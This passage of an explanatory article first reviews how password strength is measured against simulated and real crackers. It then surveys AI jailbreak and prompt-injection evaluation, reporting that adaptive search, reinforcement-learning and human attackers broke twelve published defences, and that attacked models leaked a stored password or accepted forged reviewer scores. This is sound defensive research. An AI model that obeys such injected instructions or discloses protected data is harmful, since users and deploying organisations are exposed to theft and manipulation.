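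With only eight groups to rank, a real but moderate relationship could easily miss significance, and the result at a billion guesses came close to it (*p* = 0.062). These results therefore don't show that entropy is unrelated to strength against shorter attacks. Still, the pattern is mathematically expected, because entropy depends partly on rare passwords that a short attack never reaches. Even at a trillion guesses, the entropy estimate ranked one of the dictionary policies below the plain eight-character policy, although the dictionary policy's passwords were harder to guess.

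### Passwords that only happen to fit

Most researchers don't have passwords that people created under the policy they want to study. Instead, they take a large leaked list and keep only the passwords that meet the policy's rules, as Weir and his co-workers did with RockYou. Kelley and colleagues could test this shortcut because 206 of the passwords people created under their other policies happened to meet the rules of their complex policy.

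In two attacks with training data chosen to suit complex passwords, the guesser cracked an average of 40.9% of the passwords people had made under the complex policy and 25.8% of those that met the policy without having been made under it. After the first billion guesses, the figures were 6.8% and 0.5%. Leaving out passwords from the 16-character group hardly changed the result.

The passwords that merely fitted the policy were also more varied, with 913 different patterns per thousand passwords, compared with 618 for those made under it. Kelley and colleagues suspect that the shortcut picks out the people who make the most complex passwords. Someone who adds a capital and a symbol without being told to is probably careful in other ways too. When a policy requires them, people add them in the most predictable way.

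If the same effect holds for minimum lengths, the filtered RockYou passwords in the earlier experiment were stronger than those people would have chosen under a real length requirement, and NIST's rule made even larger errors on short attacks than the experiment showed.

### Three ways to read a curve

For many purposes, a few numbers are enough to summarize a guessing curve. Bonneau defines three, all of which assume an attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is and guesses the most popular first. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of the most common password, *p*<sub>2</sub> that of the second most common, and so on.

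The first is the share of accounts that an attacker cracks with *β* guesses per account:

*λ<sub>β</sub>* = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>β</sub>*

This suits online guessing, where the site sets *β*. The second measure, *μ<sub>α</sub>*, starts from a share *α* of accounts to crack and gives the number of guesses per account the attacker must be ready to make. It is the smallest number for which the sum above reaches *α*.

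The third, *G<sub>α</sub>*, takes account of the fact that an attacker stops working on an account once it is open. It is the average number of guesses actually made per account:

*G<sub>α</sub>* = (1 − *λ*) · *μ<sub>α</sub>* + Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* · *i*

Here *λ* is the share of accounts cracked within *μ<sub>α</sub>* guesses, and the sum runs over those guesses. The first term covers the accounts that remain uncracked, where the attacker uses all *μ<sub>α</sub>* guesses on each. The second term covers the cracked accounts, where the attacker stops at the correct guess.

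Suppose a site's users choose among only four passwords, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. An attacker who gets two guesses per account cracks 0.5 + 0.25 = 75% of accounts, so *λ*<sub>2</sub> = 0.75. An attacker who wants to crack 75% of accounts needs two guesses per account, so *μ*<sub>0.75</sub> = 2. This attacker cracks half of the accounts on the first guess and a quarter on the second, and gives up on the remaining quarter after two guesses. The average is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 guesses per account, which is *G*<sub>0.75</sub>.

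| Most guesses per account | Share cracked | Average guesses made | Equivalent strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 1.42 bits |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.75 | 1.78 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 1.875 | 2 bits |

An attacker who wants 80% has to make up to three guesses and ends up with 87.5%, because success rates rise in steps.

The last column converts the success rate into bits, as before, by dividing the number of guesses by that rate and taking the base-2 logarithm of the result. Bonneau has similar conversions for the other two measures. The entropy of this distribution is 1.75 bits however many guesses the attacker makes.

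The bottom row of the table also gives the average number of guesses, 1.875, for an attacker who never gives up. For RockYou, the same average was above 2<sup>106</sup> guesses because a few accounts had random 128-bit passwords. *G<sub>α</sub>* avoids this distortion for any realistic *α* because the attacker gives up on those accounts after *μ<sub>α</sub>* guesses.

### The passwords of 69 million Yahoo users

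To calculate these measures, Bonneau needed to know how many people shared each password, but not what the passwords were. Yahoo let him place a collection program in front of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. The program combined each password with a secret random value, hashed the result and counted how often each hash appeared. The experimenters destroyed the secret value before the analysis, so nobody could use the hashes to test guesses. The counts covered 69,301,337 users.

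Against an attacker with ten guesses per account, the passwords had 9.1 bits of strength, equivalent to a random choice among about 550 passwords. The ten most popular passwords opened roughly 1.8% of accounts. Against an attacker who wants half of all accounts and can guess offline, the passwords had 21.6 bits, equivalent to a random choice among about three million. Bonneau rounds these to a rule of thumb of under 10 bits of security online and about 20 offline. He concludes that no practical amount of slow hashing can stop someone with the password file from breaking into many accounts. However, Yahoo had imposed very few rules on these passwords, and he allows that a stricter policy might have given much better results.

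He expected some groups of users to do much better than others, but found little variation. Among the groups large enough to study, strength against ten guesses ranged from 7.5 to 10.9 bits. People who had stored a payment card with Yahoo had passwords about 2 bits stronger against online guessing, apparently because they avoided the worst ones. Against offline guessing, their passwords were no different from anyone else's. A single strength score would have hidden either the improvement against online guessing or the lack of one against offline guessing.

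### How much of the curve can one trust?

Even 69 million passwords are only a sample, and the sample is least informative about rare passwords. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, give an extreme example in which everyone picks at random from 2<sup>56</sup> passwords and a researcher collects 2<sup>33</sup> of them, more than there are people in the world. A curve drawn directly from the sample would show an attacker cracking every account within 2<sup>33</sup> guesses, since the sample contains no other passwords. With that many guesses, the attacker would actually crack only 1 in 2<sup>23</sup> accounts, or about one in eight million.

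Bonneau knew about this problem, so he relied directly on his counts only for passwords that occurred at least six times and fitted a curve to estimate the rest. The fit was useful, although a statistical test rejected it as a full description of the data.

Blocki and Liu instead calculated upper and lower limits on the share of passwords cracked. These limits hold with high confidence for any distribution, as long as the passwords are independent samples. For one lower limit, they set aside some passwords, made a guessing list from the rest, and counted how many of the reserved passwords it cracked. An attacker who knew the true popularity of every password would do at least as well, apart from a small allowance for chance. For Yahoo, their limits show that 262,144 guesses per account would crack between 34.14% and 35.55% of passwords. At 67 million guesses, the range widens to between 61.76%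 and 77.72%. Bonneau's curve is therefore very reliable for smaller numbers of guesses but gives only a rough idea for larger ones.

The limits also confirmed that some of the Yahoo curves cross. With 32 guesses per account, an attacker would crack at least 2.776% of the men's passwords and at most 2.283% of the women's. With 131,072 guesses, the attacker would crack at most 30.050% of the men's and at least 32.219% of the women's. Blocki and Liu also corrected Bonneau's finding that a newer sign-up form, with a six-character minimum and a strength indicator, made almost no difference to online guessing. They found that an attacker with eight guesses would crack slightly more of the passwords from the newer form, while one with between 256 and 524,288 guesses would crack fewer.

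A site can use such limits to decide whether a defence is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker who has stolen a password file can make 16.7 million guesses per account, and the site considers making its hash function 32 times slower. The attacker could then make only 1/32 as many guesses, and the benefit is the difference in the share of accounts cracked at those two points on the curve. For passwords from the gaming site Neopets, Blocki and Liu calculate that the change would protect between 25.2% and 37.7% of all accounts. Reducing the number of login attempts allowed from 128 to 64 would protect only about half a percent. The site can weigh these benefits against the slower logins or additional lockouts that each change would cause.

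The method needs a lot of data. With 10,000 passwords, roughly the size of Kelley and colleagues' study, the gap between the upper and lower limits soon becomes wide, so researchers with small samples still have to simulate an attack with a particular guessing program. Such programs can fall well short of the best possible attacker. On passwords from the web host 000webhost, none of the leading programs Blocki and Liu examined cracked more than 14% within about 8.4 million guesses, while an attacker who knew the password distribution would have cracked at least 39.16%.

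## How well does a simulated attacker stand in for a real one?

The comparison on the 000webhost passwords was between guessing programs and an ideal attacker who knows how popular every password is, neither of which is a real attacker. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) used real attackers. They paid KoreLogic, a company that recovers passwords for large firms and runs a cracking contest, to attack the same passwords as four automated tools.

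### Four tools and a team of professionals

The passwords came from people recruited online for earlier studies. Leaked passwords were unsuitable because professional crackers already know the big leaks, and no major leak came from a site with strict password rules. The professionals attacked three sets: "complex" passwords, with at least eight characters, including all four character types, and no dictionary word; passwords with at least 16 characters; and passwords with at least 12 characters, including three or more types. They skipped ordinary eight-character passwords because the tools could already crack most of them.

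Two of the tools, the pattern-based method that Weir and his co-workers developed and a Markov model that works character by character, came from academic research. The other two were the cracking programs John the Ripper and Hashcat, which take a list of words and apply mangling rules. These rules alter each word in ways people commonly do, such as capitalising the first letter or adding digits. All four worked from the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words.

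The professionals also used John the Ripper and Hashcat, but with wordlists and rules they had refined over ten years. An analyst wrote new rules for each set before the attack, and again after 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, based on what the team had cracked by then. The professionals were less familiar with long passwords, so they could study half of each long set beforehand.

The share of passwords each tool guessed depended heavily on its settings. Hashcat guessed about 2% of the complex passwords with a small set of rules that researchers often treat as the default, and about 30% with roughly 1.4 million rules from a professional password auditor. John the Ripper improved similarly, from under 3% to 29%.

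The small rule set was the most efficient per guess of those Ur and colleagues tried with Hashcat, but it ran out after about a billion guesses, while a real attacker could make trillions more. Anyone who reported the 2% as a measure of strength would have mistaken the point where the tool ran out of guesses for the limit of the attacker's ability. Weir and colleagues had encountered the opposite problem, a dictionary far too large for a short attack. Ur and colleagues list eight earlier publications that relied on untuned settings.

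Within 10<sup>14</sup> guesses, the professionals cracked 44% of the complex passwords and 33% of each long set, more than any single tool, but they took the lead late. On the 16-character set, every tool outperformed the professionals for the first million guesses. On the 12-character set, the tools stayed ahead until past 10<sup>13</sup> guesses. The professionals had cracked very few of the 12-character passwords by then, but with the analyst's new rules they cracked about a third before 10<sup>14</sup>.

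To see where this advantage came from, Ur and colleagues had KoreLogic attack 4,239 other complex passwords with parts of its method removed. The company's own rules helped far more than its wordlist, and rewriting the rules during the attack brought another large gain. So the professionals' advantage seems to have come mostly from knowing how people alter words, including how the people who created these passwords had done it.

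### Taking the earliest guess

Few researchers can hire such a team for every study. Ur and colleagues recommend instead running several well-configured tools and giving each password the lowest guess number any of them produces. If one tool guesses a password on its five-billionth try, another on its two-millionth, and the rest never guess it, the password's guess number is two million.

Combining the tools makes a big difference for complex passwords because they crack different ones. Hashcat needed over 10<sup>13</sup> guesses to crack 30% of the complex passwords and John the Ripper needed almost 10<sup>12</sup>, but the combined measure reached 30% in just under 10<sup>11</sup>. Of the 16-character passwords cracked by at least one of Hashcat, John the Ripper and the pattern-based method, only 6% were cracked by all three.

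Ur and colleagues call the measure conservative because it tends to overestimate the attacker's success, which is the safer mistake for a defender. Up to about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, the professionals never did much better than the combined tools and often did worse. But the tools' runs were ending around that point, and some of the professionals' best work came after it. The evidence also comes from a single company.

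The combined number slightly understates how many guesses an attacker would need, because nobody knows in advance which tool will find a given password first. Running all four side by side could take up to four times as many guesses, which is a small difference on a scale of powers of ten.

The computing time each guess takes matters much more. In three days, Hashcat made 10<sup>15</sup> guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, while the Markov model made 10<sup>10</sup> on a server worth about $10,000. If a site uses a slow hash function, hashing takes up most of the attacker's time, so a tool that makes fewer but better guesses is more effective. If the hash is fast, Hashcat cracks more passwords in the same time, even though more of its guesses are wrong. The best stand-in for a real attacker therefore depends partly on how the site stores its passwords.

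### Comparing policies and judging one password

One well-configured tool is usually enough to compare password policies across large sets of passwords, because different tools lead to much the same conclusion. The ordinary eight-character passwords were easy to guess with every tool. With Hashcat, John the Ripper and the pattern-based method, the 12-character passwords also proved stronger than the complex ones after trillions of guesses.

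The estimated strength of a single password can depend heavily on the cracking tool used. Among passwords that John the Ripper or the pattern-based method cracked, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten between the two. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try, but the pattern-based method never did. That method splits a password wherever the type of character changes, so it treats this one as a series of unrelated fragments. It did guess "Abc@1993" after 48,670 tries, while John the Ripper never did. A strength meter based on either tool alone would rate some easily guessed passwords as very strong.

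Questions about what makes passwords strong are also sensitive to the tool. Here are the shares of ordinary eight-character-minimum passwords that three tools guessed, by how many types of character the password contained:

| Tool | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 63% | 52% |
| John the Ripper | 72% | 70% |
| Pattern-based method | 78% | 86% |

According to this table, a second type of character can make passwords stronger, make almost no difference, or make them weaker. Ur and colleagues recommend the earliest-guess measure for all these purposes, but consider it essential for judging individual passwords and their features.

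### An attacker who knows the whole distribution

Even four well-configured tools represent only the methods researchers have today. Blocki and Liu object that an attacker's program may be better than any public one, and may improve after a site has set its policy. They prefer to plan for the ideal attacker, because a policy good enough against that attacker won't need revising each time someone publishes a better guessing program.

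The lower limit on this attacker's success that they get from a guessing list stops improving once the list contains every password in the part of the sample they built it from. For longer attacks they use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints:

1. They lay out a fine grid of possible probabilities and treat the number of passwords at each probability as an unknown.
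2. They require the probabilities to add up to about 1 and the distribution to be consistent with the sample, including how many passwords appear once, twice, three times and so on.
3. Among all the distributions that meet these conditions, they find the one in which the attacker cracks the fewest accounts with a given number of guesses, and the one in which the attacker cracks the most.

The true distribution is almost certainly among the candidates, so the true share of cracked accounts lies between the two results. For RockYou at 130 million guesses, the technique raised the lower limit on that share from 62.64% to 72.70%. It can also reveal some unsuitable data. No distribution fitted a LinkedIn list with 177.5 million passwords but only 164.6 million email addresses, probably because many entries were duplicates.

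The leading programs also fell short of the ideal attacker on passwords from sites other than 000webhost. With about 2.1 million guesses, none of them cracked more than 42.14% of the passwords from the site Brazzers, while the ideal attacker would have cracked at least 58.05%. Counting a password as cracked once any of five programs guessed it didn't close the gap either. On the Neopets passwords, an attacker who worked through a large enough list of passwords already cracked from the same site, most popular first, soon did better than the five programs combined.

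This is consistent with the finding that the earliest guess is conservative, because the two comparisons involve different attackers. KoreLogic's analysts had seen at most about a thousand passwords from each set when they began. Blocki and Liu describe an attacker who has millions of passwords from the target site or knows their full distribution. The measure can underestimate a password's strength against an expert who is new to the site and overestimate it against a thief who has already cracked much of the file.

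### Guessers that learn during the attack

Ur and colleagues found that the professionals gained much by revising their rules partway through, and suggested that researchers try to automate this. *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength* (Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues, 2020) presents a guesser that revises its own rules this way without an expert.

The most powerful change is to add each correctly guessed password to the program's dictionary and apply the mangling rules to it too. In an attack on passwords from phpBB, a software website, the program happened to guess "phpphp", which was a real password. Altering it led to many more, because people often work a site's name into their passwords. A fixed dictionary that didn't contain the right starting word would have missed some of them.

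Two further changes control which rules the program applies. First, a neural network predicts which rules are likely to turn each word into a password a person would choose. In a typical run, the network selected only 10% to 15% of the rules, yet the program cracked nearly as many passwords as the ordinary attack, so about 90% of the ordinary attack's guesses had been wasted. Second, the program favours rules that have been succeeding during the attack, although this helped less than the other changes.

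Pasquini and colleagues tested the growing dictionary on passwords from Animoto, a video service. Starting from the 184,389 phpBB passwords, an ordinary attack cracked about 15% of the Animoto passwords, while the version that learned from its successes cracked about 80%. An ordinary attack also cracked over 80% when it started from a dictionary nearly 200 times as large. With learning, all three dictionaries they tried ended at about 80%, so a tester's poor choice of dictionary no longer makes the passwords look five times safer than they are.

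Learning helped much less when the starting dictionary was already good, and in some attacks it made the early guesses less accurate. Starting from RockYou, the full method nearly matched an almost ideal dictionary made from half of the target site's own passwords, but on a Chinese site it fell short by the end. The number of rules still mattered, because it largely determines how many guesses the program can make.

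A program that learns as it guesses is more realistic, but it also makes a password's guess number depend on other people's passwords, which doesn't happen when the guessing order is fixed. A password may be guessed early because someone else on the same site chose a similar one. Researchers then have to run the attack on the whole set, since a lookup table like the one Kelley and colleagues built requires an order fixed in advance.

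### Newer guessing models

Since then, researchers have built many guessers from neural networks, but tested them in such different ways that it was hard to say which was best. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six of them and ran them under the same conditions on eight password leaks. FLA (2016), the first neural network applied to password guessing, did best, finding 49.21% of the test passwords on average after 500 million guesses. PassGPT, a small language model trained only on passwords, found 37.21%, and none of the other four found more than 14.88%.

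The older tools were competitive on some leaks. On the two hardest, the pattern-based method came within a few percentage points of FLA, and on the smallest, Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA. Hashcat did worse on large leaks partly because it applies all its rules to one word before moving to the next, so the 500 million guesses that Corrias and colleagues allowed covered only the top of a long wordlist. That result reflects the short attack more than Hashcat itself. In tests by Ur and colleagues, Hashcat did comparatively poorly until it had made trillions of guesses. An offline attacker could make at least 200,000 times as many guesses as Corrias and colleagues allowed.

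Training data made as much difference as the choice of model. FLA guessed 45.53% of the passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, when trained on other Taobao passwords, but only 18.71% when trained on RockYou. Combining models still helped, as Ur and colleagues would have predicted, but on two of the leaks all six together guessed only about one percentage point more than FLA alone.

More specialised models have since done better than FLA. *MoPE* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts passwords by structure, such as all digits or letters followed by digits, and trains a separate expert model for each group. In offline tests it outperformed FLA by 11.17% on average, with gains from 0.52% to 38.80%.

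Language models can also guess well if they are trained on passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models did poorly in a comparison with five traditional guessing strategies, although such models have improved a great deal since. Anand and colleagues took GPT-2, an early language model trained on web text, and trained it further on RockYou passwords. After 100 million guesses, it had found 22.53% of the test passwords, compared with 19.37% for PassGPT. On a 2020 leak, without retraining, the GPT-2 model kept 79% of that success rate.

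They credit the improvement to what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary language. This is plausible, but their model also had more layers than PassGPT and went through its training data three times instead of once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. Their Hashcat baseline used the same small rule set that had guessed only 2% of the complex passwords in 2015, and they give no Hashcat result at 100 million guesses.

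Success rates from these tests are also hard to apply to a real site. The studies by Corrias and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues both count each distinct password once, so "123456" matters no more than a password that only one person used. Their percentages are therefore shares of distinct passwords, whereas Bonneau's curves and the limits on the ideal attacker describe shares of accounts. Results can also differ widely for the same model on the same leak. PassGPT found 48.85% of the RockYou test passwords in one study and 19.37% in the other, though the test sets differed and one study made five times as many guesses. Despite its lead, FLA was among the programs that fell far short of the ideal attacker on the 000webhost passwords.

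### Choosing between a real tool and an ideal attacker

A real tool's success proves that a password is guessable, but a password it misses may still be guessed by another tool. Results from real tools therefore understate the threat. Testers can reduce the gap with better settings and more tools, but they cannot measure it from the results alone. Blocki and Liu use guessing programs to set a minimum for the ideal attacker, who must do at least as well as any program. For the Brazzers passwords at 10<sup>16</sup> guesses, their other methods show that the ideal attacker would crack at least 58.62%, and adding a neural network's successes raises that minimum to 96.34%.

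Assuming an ideal attacker avoids this bias, but Blocki and Liu acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate what any real attacker can do. A site that plans for such an attacker could slow its logins to stop guesses that no thief would know to make. The limits also describe whole sets of passwords, so a user can't get a reliable guess number for a rare password from them.

A particular user might face a worse attacker than the ideal one, because the ideal attacker knows nothing about the person who chose the password. Duan and colleagues also test attacks that start from a password the same person used elsewhere and try likely variations of it, within 100 or 1,000 guesses. If a password is rare across the whole site, even the ideal attacker guesses it late, but someone who has seen its owner's old password could guess it in the first few tries.

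## What do fixed sets of jailbreak attempts miss?

Password researchers kept improving their simulated attackers, because a weak attacker made passwords look strong. Many tests of AI safeguards use a stored list of jailbreak attempts instead of a simulated attacker. The tester sends the list to a model and reports the share of attempts that succeed. A low share may mean that the safeguards are good, or only that the list is old, familiar or badly matched to the model.

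### How a fixed suite works

A fixed suite has a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks that rewrite or disguise them, and a judge. It produces a single attack success rate (ASR). Two 2024 benchmarks helped standardise this procedure.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, which made results hard to compare across papers. Changing only the amount of text the model generated for the judge to assess could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixes that amount and contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. An attack counts as a success if the model clearly tries to fulfil the request, even badly, because the benchmark tests the safeguard and not the model's skill.

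Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked well against every model, and no model that resisted all the attacks well.

HarmBench fixes the requests, the judge and the settings, but some of its attack programs still search for new inputs against each model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also publishes the exact inputs that each attack produced, so that anyone can send them to another model or test a new defence against them. Its suite has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless requests expose a model that avoids jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything. The researchers chose an open-weight model as the judge, and it agreed with expert labels on 90.7% of 300 responses. GPT-4 agreed almost as often, but its owner could change it at any time, which would make later results no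 longer comparable with earlier ones.

Their first results show how much the score depends on which attacks are in the set:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that revises its own attempts | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Gradient-based search | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-tuned template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

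A tester who used only the first three attacks would have reported a success rate of at most 3% against Llama-2, but the fourth attack succeeded 90% of the time. This resembles the password result from running John the Ripper with a badly chosen dictionary.

Later suites focus more on AI agents, which use tools and read text from outside sources. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) presents one built from 194,331 different crowdsourced attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still calls HarmBench especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training. But Andy Zou, a HarmBench co-author, warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that doing well on such benchmarks can give "a false sense of security", because their contents are fixed and their attacks don't adapt. He had an alternative to promote, a new public red-teaming platform, but the evidence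 largely supports him.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already made this mistake with programs that classify images. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. Many papers showed that their proposed defences stopped existing attacks. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke published defences by tailoring an attack to each one.

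Standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's answer. Some defences only hid or scrambled the gradient, so the standard attacks failed. But changes that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

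Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't help much either, because the classifier soon failed against new alterations. When researchers computed new attacks against the classifier as it learned, it became meaningfully robust, but only against the kinds of alteration they had used.

A program using little compute could find attacks on image classifiers far better than any person could, but programs that attack language models are slow and unreliable by comparison. One well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single short string. Nasr and colleagues think researchers now fall back on stored attacks, or on standard attack programs run with little compute, because these attacks need so much of it. They think language-model defences are tested less well now than image classifiers were a decade ago.

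### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues got past, most of which had looked almost unbreakable in their original tests, were of four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
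- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The gradient-based attacker needs access to the model's internals, and they used it only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that they trained on the results of its own attempts. The search attacker uses a language model to revise its most promising attempts. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

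MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the search attacker raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same attacker got past it every time.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other seven defences with both a static and an adaptive attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. The static attack was a template that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack was the search attacker, with up to 800 queries per task.

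| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

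(The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible.)

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer could have added any of the seven defences and reported a perfect score. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting helped this model considerably and PromptGuard made no difference.

These attacks were also fairly cheap. The median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

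People did even better than the search attacker. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search attacker succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try each task and only one had to succeed, whereas the search attacker had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

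The study does not show that every defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them on most of the chosen tasks. Such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The researchers also tested ten of the twelve defences against prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. Both failed almost completely, but two defences provide much thinner evidence about misuse safeguards than the headline suggests.

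Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues think filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but the filters they tested also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence and only 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant filter.

Nasr and colleagues mainly advise anyone who proposes a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. A test can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it is robust, so they regard resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn developers not to treat the paper's particular attacks as a new target to beat. They say companies should keep paying human red teams and tell them exactly which defences are in place. Academic researchers should spend time attacking their own defence by hand, then publish code that others can easily try. Nasr and colleagues checked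 all their own successful attacks by hand because automated judges make mistakes that an attacking program can learn to exploit.

### What adaptation adds

An adaptive attacker often has more computing power, knowledge, and attempts than a static one. Two other studies help separate these advantages.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open-weight models. Half of its 100 test cases tried to make the agent do something directly harmful, and half tried to make it steal data. With no defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama-3 agent. The defences mostly lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case. The Llama-3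 agent was therefore far more vulnerable to fitted attacks with a defence than to the original attacks without one.

They also tested two of the defences with an attack that a program had optimised against the undefended agent. One flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Fitted to the defence |
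|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging improbable text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Flagging improbable text | Llama-3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3 | 8% | 54% |

Both columns show results from automated, optimised attacks, so most of the gap between them comes from designing the attack around the defence. However, this attacker had full access to the model and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial system would lack. Zhan and colleagues also tested only one defence at a time, and they expect combinations to be stronger.

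*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) instead examined what an attacker gains from seeing the target's responses. In its benchmark, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the responses to them, but the defender starts each round afresh, as if in a new chat.

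Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The table uses their newer figures.)

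A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. But the rates started low partly because the researchers revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. In other scenarios, the rates might start higher and rise less.

An attacker with 15 attempts might also do better than an attacker with one through luck alone. To test this, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without showing them what had happened in earlier ones. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36. With so few contests, the true win rate without history could still be nearly 10%, but feedback clearly made a large difference. The benefit also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 winning 11 of its 18 contests with feedback and GPT-5.4 only two of its 18.

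In a separate test, the success rate fell from 57% to 31% when defenders could see the earlier rounds.

The benchmark also shows that models with similar overall results can differ widely in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall results too close to tell apart, but in a larger follow-up, Opus revealed the previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. When the attacker invented new reviewer scores to get a rejected paper accepted, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. A company choosing a model for one of these jobs would learn little from the average over all 21 scenarios.

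### Why a low score can mislead

Fixed suites fail for several reasons, and a better list would fix only some of them.

Developers often tune a defence to the attacks they know. Mazeika and colleagues saw this in a defence they trained against a continually updated gradient-based attack. That attack succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2, one of the most robust models they had tested. The defence also helped against other attacks, but less against those that worked differently. Partial success on unfamiliar cases is still useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker can keep choosing the cases that the training missed. A suite of attacks can reduce this problem by including kinds the developer has not seen.

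Stored attacks also become outdated. The hand-written template in JailbreakBench worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular. If so, the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would respond to a new template.

Even a recent attack may work only on the model it was made for. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attempts without changes. They worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A model can therefore look safe because the people who built the suite collected their attacks from a different model. Stored attacks are like passwords that happen to fit a policy, because nobody created either in response to the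 rule or defence under test.

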